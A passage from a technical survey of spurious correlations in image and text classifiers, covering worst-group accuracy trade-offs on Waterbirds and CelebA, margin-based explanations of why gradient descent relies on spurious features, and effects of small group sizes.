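Premise 2 fails if some birds can't be seen. Suppose that 95% of each class appears on its usual background, and that in every group 2% of the birds are completely hidden by reeds or leaves while the rest are in plain view. For a hidden bird, the guess most likely to be right is the class that usually goes with the background. That guess is right for every hidden bird in the majority groups and wrong for every one in the minority groups, so average accuracy is 99.9% and worst-group accuracy is 98%.

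A classifier can do better on the worst group only by sometimes guessing against the background. If it answers "waterbird" for a share $a$ of the empty land pictures, it is right on a share $a$ of the hidden waterbirds on land and $1-a$ of the hidden landbirds on land. One of these shares is at most a half, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 99%. To reach 99%, the classifier has to guess between the two labels with equal probability for every hidden bird, and its average accuracy then falls to 99% as well. Gaining one point of worst-group accuracy therefore lowers average accuracy by 0.9 points, and no training method can avoid this trade-off.

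Waterbirds has a related defect. The landscape photographs behind the birds sometimes contain other birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a duck. *MaskTune* removed such pictures by hand and corrected the mislabelled species. On the cleaned dataset, group DRO had an average accuracy of 94.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, against 94.0% and 80.8% for ERM. The lack of a trade-off is consistent with the argument, but the evidence is weak because group DRO with a strong penalty also beat ERM on both measures on the uncorrected data.

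Testing with the backgrounds removed gives a better idea of how often the bird is readable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that an ERM network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples had 38.4% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the birds stood against plain grey. So the bird alone carries enough information for at least 94% accuracy. The remaining 6% could be unreadable birds, wrong labels or ordinary failures of the network, and this test can't separate them.

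Blurred pictures raise a different problem if people assign the labels by eye. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that someone labelling a blurred object may rely on the background. If every labeller did this in the same way, the recorded label would depend on the bird in clear pictures and on the background in blurred ones, but it would still be a function of the whole input. A classifier that followed the same rule would match every recorded label, so the proof would still hold with $h(x)$ in place of $h(c(x))$, and no trade-off would be forced.

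But that classifier would use the spurious feature, and its perfect score would be misleading. A blurred waterbird on land would carry the label "landbird", which would put it in a majority group. The minority groups would then contain no blurred pictures, so worst-group accuracy couldn't reveal the problem.

### A rule too complex for the model

The capacity objection to premise 3 is that the model may be too simple to express the right rule, even if that rule exists. A small example shows how this creates a trade-off. Let the core feature consist of two bits, $u$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This rule is called exclusive or, and Ahuja and colleagues use a noisy version of it in one of their examples. Let the spurious feature be a third bit, $a$, that equals the label 95% of the time.

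A linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. No linear classifier can compute exclusive or. Increasing either bit from 0 to 1 must raise the sum when the other bit is 0 and lower it when the other bit is 1, and a fixed weight can't do both. The best that linear classifiers can do with the three bits is as follows, in per cent:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
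|---|---|---|
| Linear, best on average | 96.25 | 0 |
| Linear, best on the worst group | 75 | 50 |
| Exclusive-or rule | 100 | 100 |

The first row comes from a classifier that outputs 1 when $u + v + 2a$ exceeds 2.5. When $a$ is 0, it always outputs 0, so it is wrong on every example with label 1 and $a = 0$. The second row comes from a classifier that does not use $a$ and outputs 1 when either $u$ or $v$ is 1. Among linear classifiers, the trade-off is severe, and more data or a better training method would not remove it.

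However, this is a limit of the model class rather than a forced trade-off, since the exclusive-or rule has no trade-off. A richer input can remove the limit. The label equals $u + v - 2uv$, which is linear in the inputs if the model also receives the product $uv$. Nagarajan and colleagues do something similar with handwritten digits by passing each image through a large layer of random weights, after which a linear classifier can separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

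Limited network capacity is a weak objection for the image benchmarks. *MaskTune* notes that deep networks can fit even random labels, but this proves only that they can memorize training examples. The 94% on grey backgrounds is better evidence. It was measured on new pictures, so it shows that an ordinary network can express a rule close to the right one.

### Fully informative and fully predictive features

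Two similar terms need separating, because only one of them supports the argument. Ahuja and colleagues consider several environments, each with its own distribution of data, and a function $\Phi$ that extracts the core feature from an input. They call the core feature fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the input once the core feature is known:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid \Phi(x)).$$

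A feature is partially informative if, in at least one environment, the rest of the input adds information about the label. A core feature is fully predictive if $P(y \mid \Phi(x))$ is always 0 or 1. Every fully predictive feature is fully informative, because the rest of the input can't add information once the feature determines the label. A fully informative feature may not be fully predictive, because the label can be uncertain even given the whole input.

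Their own model of the fully informative case allows for such doubt. A linear rule turns the core feature into a label, which then flips with probability $q$, below one half, independently of both the core and the spurious feature. With $q$ = 10%, one gull in ten carries the label "landbird" on a beach and in a forest alike, so the background doesn't help predict which ones. The core feature is fully informative, but even the correct rule is wrong 10% of the time. The core feature is fully predictive only when $q = 0$.

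| Core feature | Does the background add information? | Does the Bayes-optimal classifier need the background? | Can a classifier be right on every example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive | No | No | Yes |
| Fully informative, with label noise | No | No | No |
| Partially informative | Yes | Sometimes | Only if core and spurious feature together fix the label |

Puli and colleagues observe that independence alone is enough for the Bayes-optimal classifier to rely only on the core feature. They mention CivilComments, where some comments have ambiguous labels, as a dataset that may have no perfect stable feature. Their observation is correct, but independence guarantees only that the core rule has the highest average accuracy on the training distribution. The core rule may not have the highest worst-group accuracy, because a flipped label also moves the example into another group.

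Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative core features. They include two photographic datasets, Terra Incognita and COCO, because they assume the labellers didn't need the background. That assumption is reasonable for clear photographs, but they didn't test it. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is only partially informative by design, because the colours follow the label after the random flip and so carry information that the shape lacks.

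### The same dispute over adversarial robustness

Researchers who study adversarial robustness, a classifier's resistance to small changes that an attacker makes to its input, have had a similar disagreement. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a distribution with one strong feature that matches the label, for example, 95% of the time, and many weak features that each match it only slightly better than chance. Together the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. A classifier must use them to get much above 95% accuracy, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that accuracy under attack therefore falls towards zero as ordinary accuracy approaches 100%. Nagarajan and colleagues count this among the explanations that depend on a core feature that only partly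 predicts the label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that in standard image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, images of different classes are further apart than twice the size of the usual attack. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere near each image can therefore be both accurate and robust, and they blamed the observed loss of accuracy on training methods. Separated classes play the same role in their argument as a fully predictive core feature does for Waterbirds. However, they measured distances between images in the datasets, and new images could lie closer together.

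### When the training data fit two rules

The argument proves that a perfect classifier exists, but not that it can be found from the training data. The clearest case is Waterbirds-100%, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. All three premises can still hold, and a rule based on the bird would still be right on every test picture, so no trade-off is forced. But the training data give no reason to prefer this rule to one that uses only the background.

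*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. The training pictures fall into two groups, waterbirds on water with label 0 and landbirds on land with label 1. If the task changes from telling the birds apart to telling water from land, the pictures and numeric labels stay the same, but the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the spurious one. An algorithm given only the pictures and numeric labels therefore can't determine which task it has.

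Group DRO and reweighting don't help, because the rule that uses the bird and the rule that uses the background both classify every example in the two training groups correctly, so both have zero error under any weighting. More pictures from those two groups don't help either. The claim that the best predictor on the training distribution is also the best elsewhere therefore further requires the training distribution to include some examples from every group. If a waterbird on land can never occur in training, $P(y \mid x)$ is undefined for such a picture.

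Liu and colleagues compared methods on the ordinary benchmark, with its 95% correlation, and on the 100% version. They report these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Waterbirds, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| DFR (last layer retrained on balanced data) | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| SupER (their method) | 84.4 | 79.7 |
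| ERM with backgrounds removed | 85.6 | 83.0 |

Group DRO and DFR lose most of their advantage over ERM once the minority groups disappear. SupER loses less than five points because it gets information from outside the dataset about which of the two tasks is intended. A second model, CLIP, which matches pictures with text, marks the region of each picture that fits the word "bird", and SupER predicts from the features that go with that region.

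None of the methods scores zero on the worst group, as a pure background rule would, probably because pretraining on other photographs gave the networks some ability to recognise birds. The last row isn't an upper limit, although Liu and colleagues call it a "ceiling" reference, since DFR beats it on the ordinary benchmark. They suggest that methods may have overfitted to that benchmark. Another possible explanation, given the 94% on grey backgrounds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, is that Liu and colleagues' ERM run extracted less information from the bird than is possible.

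Training data can also leave the core rule undetermined. Ahuja and colleagues prove this for linear classification when the core features form two separate clusters in training, one for each label. Many boundaries fit in the gap between the clusters and classify every training example correctly. If test examples can fall in the gap, then for any deterministic algorithm there is some environment in which its error exceeds the unavoidable noise level $q$. Bird species that resemble neither class in the training set would pose this problem, even against a grey background.

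The background rule no longer fits the data when the training set has even a few minority examples, as in ordinary Waterbirds, but a classifier may still give the background some weight. In a two-feature example from Ahuja and colleagues, a linear classifier can use the spurious feature and still be right in all four groups, as long as it gives the core feature more weight.

In practice, models often rely on a spurious feature even when a core feature fully predicts the label. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on artificial data with a perfect core feature and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. A linear rule that used only the core feature would have classified every example in both sets correctly.

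## Why gradient descent relies on the spurious feature anyway

The data in that experiment were simple enough to trace why training missed the perfect classifier.

### A linear task with a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues start with a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a spurious cue $z$, which equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each input is a row of $d$ numbers:

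$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta_1, \ldots, \delta_{d-2}).$$

The first number is the cue, multiplied by a constant $B$. The second is the core feature, which equals the label and so predicts it perfectly. The others are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and contain no information about the label. A linear classifier has a weight $w_z$ for the cue, a weight $w_y$ for the core feature and a list of weights $w_e$ for the noise. It predicts the sign of the weighted sum $f(x)$.

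The experiment used $B = 10$, $d = 300$, 1,000 training examples with $\rho = 0.9$ and 1,000 test examples with $\rho = 0.1$. Test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the training data. The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$ by then, so gradient descent had fit the training data well.

On new examples, the classifier got about 90% right in the majority groups and about 30% right in the minority groups. A linear classifier that gives the core feature more influence than the cue gets at least half of each group right, so this one must rely more on the cue. It had still classified the minority training examples correctly, even though the cue is wrong for them, so it must have memorised them through their noise.

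At the training proportions, group accuracies of 90% and 30% give an average of about 84%. The classifier therefore did worse than the core rule on average as well as on the worst group, so there was no trade-off here.

### Why the cue costs less than the core feature

The margin of an example, $m = y f(x)$, is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the weights. The predictions depend only on the weights' proportions, which approach those of the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

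Gradient descent favors classifiers with a small sum of squared weights. The core rule sets $w_y = 1$ and everything else to zero, so its sum is 1. The cue is ten times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 0.1 on the cue gives every majority example a margin of 1, with a sum of only 0.01. That weight gives the $k$ minority examples a margin of −1, so the classifier has to correct them in some other way.

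It can do so with the noise. Each minority example has its own long row of random numbers, and long random rows barely overlap. If the classifier adds a small multiple $\gamma$ of each minority example's noise, with the sign of its label, to $w_e$, that example's margin rises by about $\gamma d$ and the other margins change little. Raising the margin from −1 to 1 takes $\gamma = 2/d$, and the price of all $k$ corrections is about $\gamma^2 k d = 4k/d$. The total is

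$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With ten exceptions among 1,000 examples, 800 dimensions and $B = 10$, the squared norm is 0.06. Chance overlaps between the rows of noise increase it somewhat, but it stays well below the core rule's squared norm of 1.

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues turns this comparison into a guarantee. It has four conditions, in which $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants:

1. The number of training examples, $n$, is above some fixed number.
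2. Fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions ($k < n/10$).
3. The input has enough dimensions: $d \ge C_1 k \log(3n)$.
4. The cue is large enough: $B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$.

Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the maximum-margin classifier gives the cue more influence than the core feature, $B w_z > w_y$. On a new minority example, the cue and the core feature favour opposite labels, so their sum favours the wrong one. The noise is equally likely to favour either label, so the classifier is right less than half the time.

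Many papers attribute this kind of failure to overparameterisation, meaning that the model has more parameters than training examples. Here the classifier had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples, a case covered by a corollary to the theorem. The third condition compares the number of dimensions with the number of exceptions, not the total number of examples. The cue classifies the majority correctly, so the classifier needs only enough noise dimensions to memorise the few remaining examples. The data also stay separable as examples are added, because the core feature always separates the two labels, so the logistic loss continues to push towards a maximum-margin solution.

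The theorem does not cover the experiment. Working through the proof gives a $C_1$ of more than five million, so the run's 100 or so exceptions would require over four billion dimensions. Proof constants are usually far larger than necessary, but the simple formula for the squared weight norm needed to memorize the exceptions also fails to explain the run. With 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions, $4k/d$ is about 1.3, which is more than the core rule needs. The run is good evidence that ordinary training can miss a perfect classifier and weaker evidence that the maximum margin is the reason. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly, and after 50,000 passes the weights may still have reflected what the classifier learned first.

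Other runs fit the idea that memorising requires smaller weights when there are more noise dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the classifier reached 100% test accuracy, though it still gave the cue some weight. With 800 dimensions, it reached only about 50%, even with a weak penalty on the size of the weights. Stronger penalties made test accuracy worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the cue because using it requires the smallest weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also finds that reliance on the spurious feature in regression depends on the strength of the penalty and on how the features vary together.

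The result depends on the noise. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that ordinary training learns only the core feature when that feature predicts the label perfectly, but their inputs contained no extra noise dimensions, so a classifier could not memorise exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### Equal margins

A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. One that relies on the spurious feature gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples, unless the noise offsets the whole difference. Puli and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that in the linear task, if there are more examples than dimensions, a classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must use the core feature alone.

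The proof works by counting equations. If the cue has any weight, it raises the margin of every majority example and lowers that of every minority example by the same amount, and the noise would have to cancel this exactly for every example. This gives $n$ equations in $d-2$ unknown noise weights. With random noise and more equations than unknowns, the probability of a solution is zero.

This suggests changing the loss so that very large margins no longer pay. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, which they call margin control:

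- $\sigma$-damp replaces the margin in the logistic loss with $m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ a constant. This quantity peaks at $0.278\,T$, so the loss rises again if the margin grows beyond the peak.
- $\sigma$-stitch equals the logistic loss up to a chosen margin $u$ and rises beyond it as a mirror image.
- Marg-log adds the penalty $\lambda\log(1+|f(x)|^2)$ to the logistic loss.
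- Spectral decoupling, an earlier method, adds $\lambda|f(x)|^2$.

On the linear task, classifiers trained with these losses reached nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 passes. A two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions reached 100% test accuracy with margin control, but under 50% with the ordinary loss after 40,000 passes.

On the benchmarks, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model for CivilComments. They gave the two classes different margin targets, because all three datasets have far more examples of one label than of the other. They compared the losses with ERM, with Just Train Twice and with Correct-n-Contrast, a method that trains a second network to give similar internal features to examples with the same label but different spurious features. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, with standard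 deviations over two runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 2.4 | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 60.1 ± 0.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |
| $\sigma$-damp | 78.6 ± 1.1 | 79.4 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 0.4 |
| $\sigma$-stitch | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 67.8 ± 2.8 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 ± 1.9 | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 68.4 ± 1.8 |
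| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 81.4 ± 2.5 | 69.9 ± 1.1 |

The best margin-control loss beats ERM by about ten points on each benchmark. On Waterbirds the gap is several times the standard deviations, but on CelebA it is only about as large as ERM's standard deviation, so the two ERM runs were at least 13 points apart. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice does as well as the best margin-control loss. The best loss also differs between benchmarks, and picking the top result from four losses slightly overstates the approach's advantage.

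All these methods used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. Without any group labels, the best margin-control loss reached 78.7% on Waterbirds, 76.7% on CelebA and 67.8% on CivilComments, compared with 69.1%, 57.5% and 60.7% for ERM. Just Train Twice fell below ERM on CelebA and CivilComments without these labels.

Puli and colleagues report no average accuracies for these runs, so the table can't show whether margin control raises worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. That would take a separate check on the same trained models. Theorem 2 doesn't settle the question either, because it applies only when there are fewer parameters than examples, and these networks have far more. With more parameters than examples, many different equal-margin solutions exist, and some of them use the background. The results are still well below those of a perfect classifier,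 though wrong labels explain part of the gap on CelebA.

### Learning rates and batch sizes

ERM's results on CelebA depend heavily on two training settings, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights). Only two of eight combinations gave ERM a worst-group accuracy above 60%, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. In ERM's best run, which used a larger learning rate and weight decay, the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps and strong decay have an effect similar to margin control because they make training too unstable for the margins to grow very large.

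*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) supports the link between large steps and robustness but offers a different mechanism. It analyses an idealised network in which one part responds to the core feature and another to the spurious feature. Minority examples that the network confidently misclassifies produce large gradients in the spurious part, while majority examples it already classifies correctly produce almost none.

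Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the part of a network that responds to the spurious feature, while small-batch steps mainly train the part that responds to the core feature. Their theory assumes that these two parts already exist, and it uses squared error, so it doesn't depend on the slow growth of margins under logistic loss. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images, which contained no information about the digit, increased it. The effect of noise fits the account of memorised exceptions, but it could also mean that noise makes the digit's shape harder to learn than its colour.

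### A dispute over the margin explanation

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the maximum margin is the only major cause. (The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another.) They study linear networks on data that form several round clusters, with most examples in the clusters where the spurious feature agrees with the label. For squared error, and for cluster centres at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

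$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance within cluster $i$.

The clusters' shares of the data matter more when the variance is large. Suppose that two clusters contain 45% and 5% of the data and that both centres are at distance 1 from the origin. If every cluster has a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the large cluster has little advantage. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, and the large cluster has more than six times the influence. This imbalance comes from squared error, which does not tend to enlarge margins without limit.

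Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the decision boundary converges to the one squared error produces. If that boundary favours the spurious feature, controlling the margins can't remove the model's reliance on it.

The two results are compatible because they concern different data. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the core coordinate equals the label exactly. A squared-error fit that uses only this coordinate has zero error, and with more examples than dimensions no other fit does. When the clusters overlap, no linear rule is exact, and larger clusters have more influence on the best fit. So margin control should work best when a network's internal features represent the core feature cleanly. A bird's appearance varies a lot between photographs, so the cluster model is more realistic for Waterbirds, at least until a network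 learns to ignore this variation.

The evidence from real networks is weaker than the proof. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and found that the directions the network learns fastest matched the spurious labels better than the true labels. But they chose those spurious labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions on the test set, so some of the match came from how they chose the labels.

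### Learning with unlimited data

Memorisation is impossible when every training step uses fresh examples, so the price comparison no longer applies. Networks still learn the spurious feature first in such experiments, because it produces the larger gradient. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this: the spurious feature grows faster early in training if

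$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In the linear task the left side is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and the right side is 1.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use inputs that are rows of 1s and −1s. The label equals the core feature, which is the product of one set of these numbers, for example ten of them. The spurious feature is the product of a smaller, separate set, for example four, and is easier for a network to learn because it multiplies fewer numbers. The two features agree in a chosen share $\rho$ of the examples.

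With fresh examples at every step, two-layer networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Training time changed little with the share $\rho$ up to a threshold, then rose steeply. Still, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance.

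A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and predicts each label with the right confidence, $\rho$. The remaining error is $1-\rho$ on a majority example and $\rho$ on a minority example. Weighted by the group shares, these errors add up to $2\rho(1-\rho)$, compared with $1/2$ for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient that teaches the core feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

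$$4\rho(1-\rho),$$

which is 0.36 when the features agree 90% of the time, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. It never reaches zero as long as some minority examples remain.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks kept the spurious feature after they had learned the core feature. A network with limited confidence in the core feature can still lower its loss a little by also using the spurious one. The researchers found the two features mostly in separate neurons, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data works so well. The new last layer can reduce the weights on the neurons that respond to the spurious feature.

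LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a stronger version of the delay for one case. The label is the exclusive or of two inputs, a third input is the spurious feature, and the remaining inputs are noise. There is no label noise, and a network with four neurons can compute the right answer. Their proof applies to a two-layer network trained with the logistic loss on small batches of fresh examples, without the simplifications that earlier proofs needed.

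If the minority share shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds at a number of steps that would be enough to learn exclusive or if the spurious feature were absent. Training passes through two main phases:

1. The spurious weights grow exponentially, until the network's answer follows the third input almost everywhere.
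2. The majority examples then have large margins and produce hardly any gradient. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the weights for exclusive or barely grow at all.

The theorem describes the network at a particular moment and doesn't prove that it would never learn the rule. When the minority share stays fixed, the outcome is different. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority share, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, several neurons began to learn exclusive or at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core weight grows at a rate of

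$$2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

This is 0.40 when the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and 0.09 at 99%, so the core feature takes more than four times as long to overtake the spurious one at 99% as at 90%.

These results weaken one of Puli and colleagues' arguments, that a preference for simple features describes only early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. In the calculations with unlimited data, the feature learned early removes most of the gradient that would teach the later one. However, this explains a delay, whereas the maximum-margin solution would keep relying on the spurious feature however long training continued. Both explanations can apply to a benchmark with few minority examples, because the network can memorise those examples before it has learned the core feature well.

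Which feature a network prefers also depends on its design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Networks with ReLU activations, the usual choice for the function each neuron applies to its input, tended to learn a shortcut. The networks could be steered towards either the digit or the photograph by replacing ReLU with activation functions learned for that purpose.

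## Small groups and the cost of finite data

In some experiments, networks trained on unlimited fresh examples eventually classified every group correctly. Real benchmarks have a fixed and sometimes tiny number of minority examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. A network can classify all 56 correctly and still misclassify many new images of waterbirds on land. The usual remedies raise accuracy on such small groups but often lower average accuracy.

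### Why a perfect fit doesn't carry over

If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is 85%, its accuracy on a random sample of 56 pictures from that group will typically be about 5 points too high or too low. With 3,498 pictures, the error is typically about 0.6 points. Training biases accuracy on the sample upward, because it selects a classifier for doing well on that sample, and some candidates do well partly by luck.

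Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the size of this bias. If a method chooses among $M$ classifiers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of them has a training accuracy on group $g$ that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2 n_g}}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is 30 percentage points for a group of 56 and less than 4 for a group of 3,498. A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 classifiers, so the bound gives little information about the gap in a real network. It is useful for its dependence on group size, since it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

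In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 comparison of group DRO and ERM, the group DRO network trained on Waterbirds with the strong penalty had training accuracy 15.4 points higher than its test accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point higher in the largest. Its test accuracy was lowest in the smallest group, waterbirds on land, at 84.6%, so it must have classified all 56 of that group's training pictures correctly. It misclassified about 99 of the group's 642 test pictures.

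They used the square-root rule to adjust group DRO. The adjusted method minimises the highest estimated test loss instead of the highest training loss:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ is tuned on validation data. The added term is the same for every classifier, so it only affects which group counts as the worst. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore prioritizes the small group until its loss is well below that of the large one. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and the larger groups did worse than the small ones.

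The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Two datasets don't establish a rule, and Sagawa and colleagues note that the penalty alone had already evened out the gaps better on CelebA than on Waterbirds. But the term the adjustment adds approaches zero as the groups grow, so any resulting loss disappears with enough data.

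### Removing the spurious feature can raise average error

Finite data can also make the spurious feature useful, even when the core features already contain all of its information. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for noiseless linear regression in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The target is a weighted sum of the core features, $y = \theta^\star \cdot z$, and the spurious feature is another weighted sum of them, $s = \beta^\star \cdot z$. They compare a core model, which predicts $y$ from $z$ alone, with a full model, which uses both $z$ and $s$.

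When there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in this setting. One of their examples has three core features and a single training example:

- The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$.
- The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$.
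- The training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, which gives $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

The core model has to put a weight of 2 on $z_1$, and it leaves the other two weights at zero because the training example reveals nothing about them. Its sum of squares is 4. The full model can split the work by putting a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and a weight of 1 on $s$, which also predicts $y = 2$ and has a sum of squares of only 2. Writing out $s$ in terms of $z$ shows what the full model predicts for other inputs:

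$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

The full model happens to have the right weight for $z_2$, but its weight for $z_3$ has the wrong sign, which is worse than the core model's weight of zero.

To turn this into a comparison of groups, suppose that 90% of test inputs have the form $(1, \pm 1, 0)$ and 10% have the form $(1, 0, \pm 1)$. Now add the training examples $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ one at a time. The mean squared errors are:

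| Training examples | Model | Common group | Rare group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Core | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Full | 0 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Two | Core | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| | Full | 0 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Three | Core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one training example, removing the spurious feature lowers worst-group error from 16 to 4 but raises average error from 1.6 to 4. This trade-off occurs even though the core features determine the target exactly. With two examples, the model without the spurious feature has lower error on both measures. With three, the training examples cover every direction of the input, and both models predict the target exactly.

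Their general result is that removing the spurious feature $s$ raises the error when two conditions hold. The weights $\theta^\star$ and $\beta^\star$ are related in the same way in the directions that the training data cover and in those they miss, and the relation in the missing directions is strong enough. Whether removing $s$ helps therefore depends on which inputs appear in training and testing, and balancing the data so that $s$ and $y$ are unrelated does not guarantee that it will.

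This example is narrower than Waterbirds, where the bird doesn't determine the background, because here $s$ is a fixed function of the core features in the test data too. It does prove that average performance can drop solely because there are too few examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a related trade-off for models fitted by ERM, between their reliance on the spurious feature and their test loss on data like the training data.

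Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled images for each of two tasks. In the first, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the label is the left digit. The spurious feature is the recorded class of the right digit, which matches the left digit's class 90% of the time. In the second, the label is whether a person in CelebA wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is a record of whether they wear earrings. The core model still sees the whole image, including the right digit or the earrings, but is not given the recorded value.

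They tried to recover the lost accuracy with self-training. The full model labels 50,000 unlabelled images, and a new model that doesn't receive the spurious feature then trains on those labels together with the original 1,000. The accuracies below, in per cent, are means over 50 runs:

| Task | Model | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | Full | 92.7 | 53.4 |
| | Core | 92.1 | 64.1 |
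| | Core with self-training | 92.7 | 56.7 |
| Lipstick | Full | 83.5 | 33.3 |
| | Core | 82.5 | 59.1 |
| | Core with self-training | 83.2 | 58.7 |

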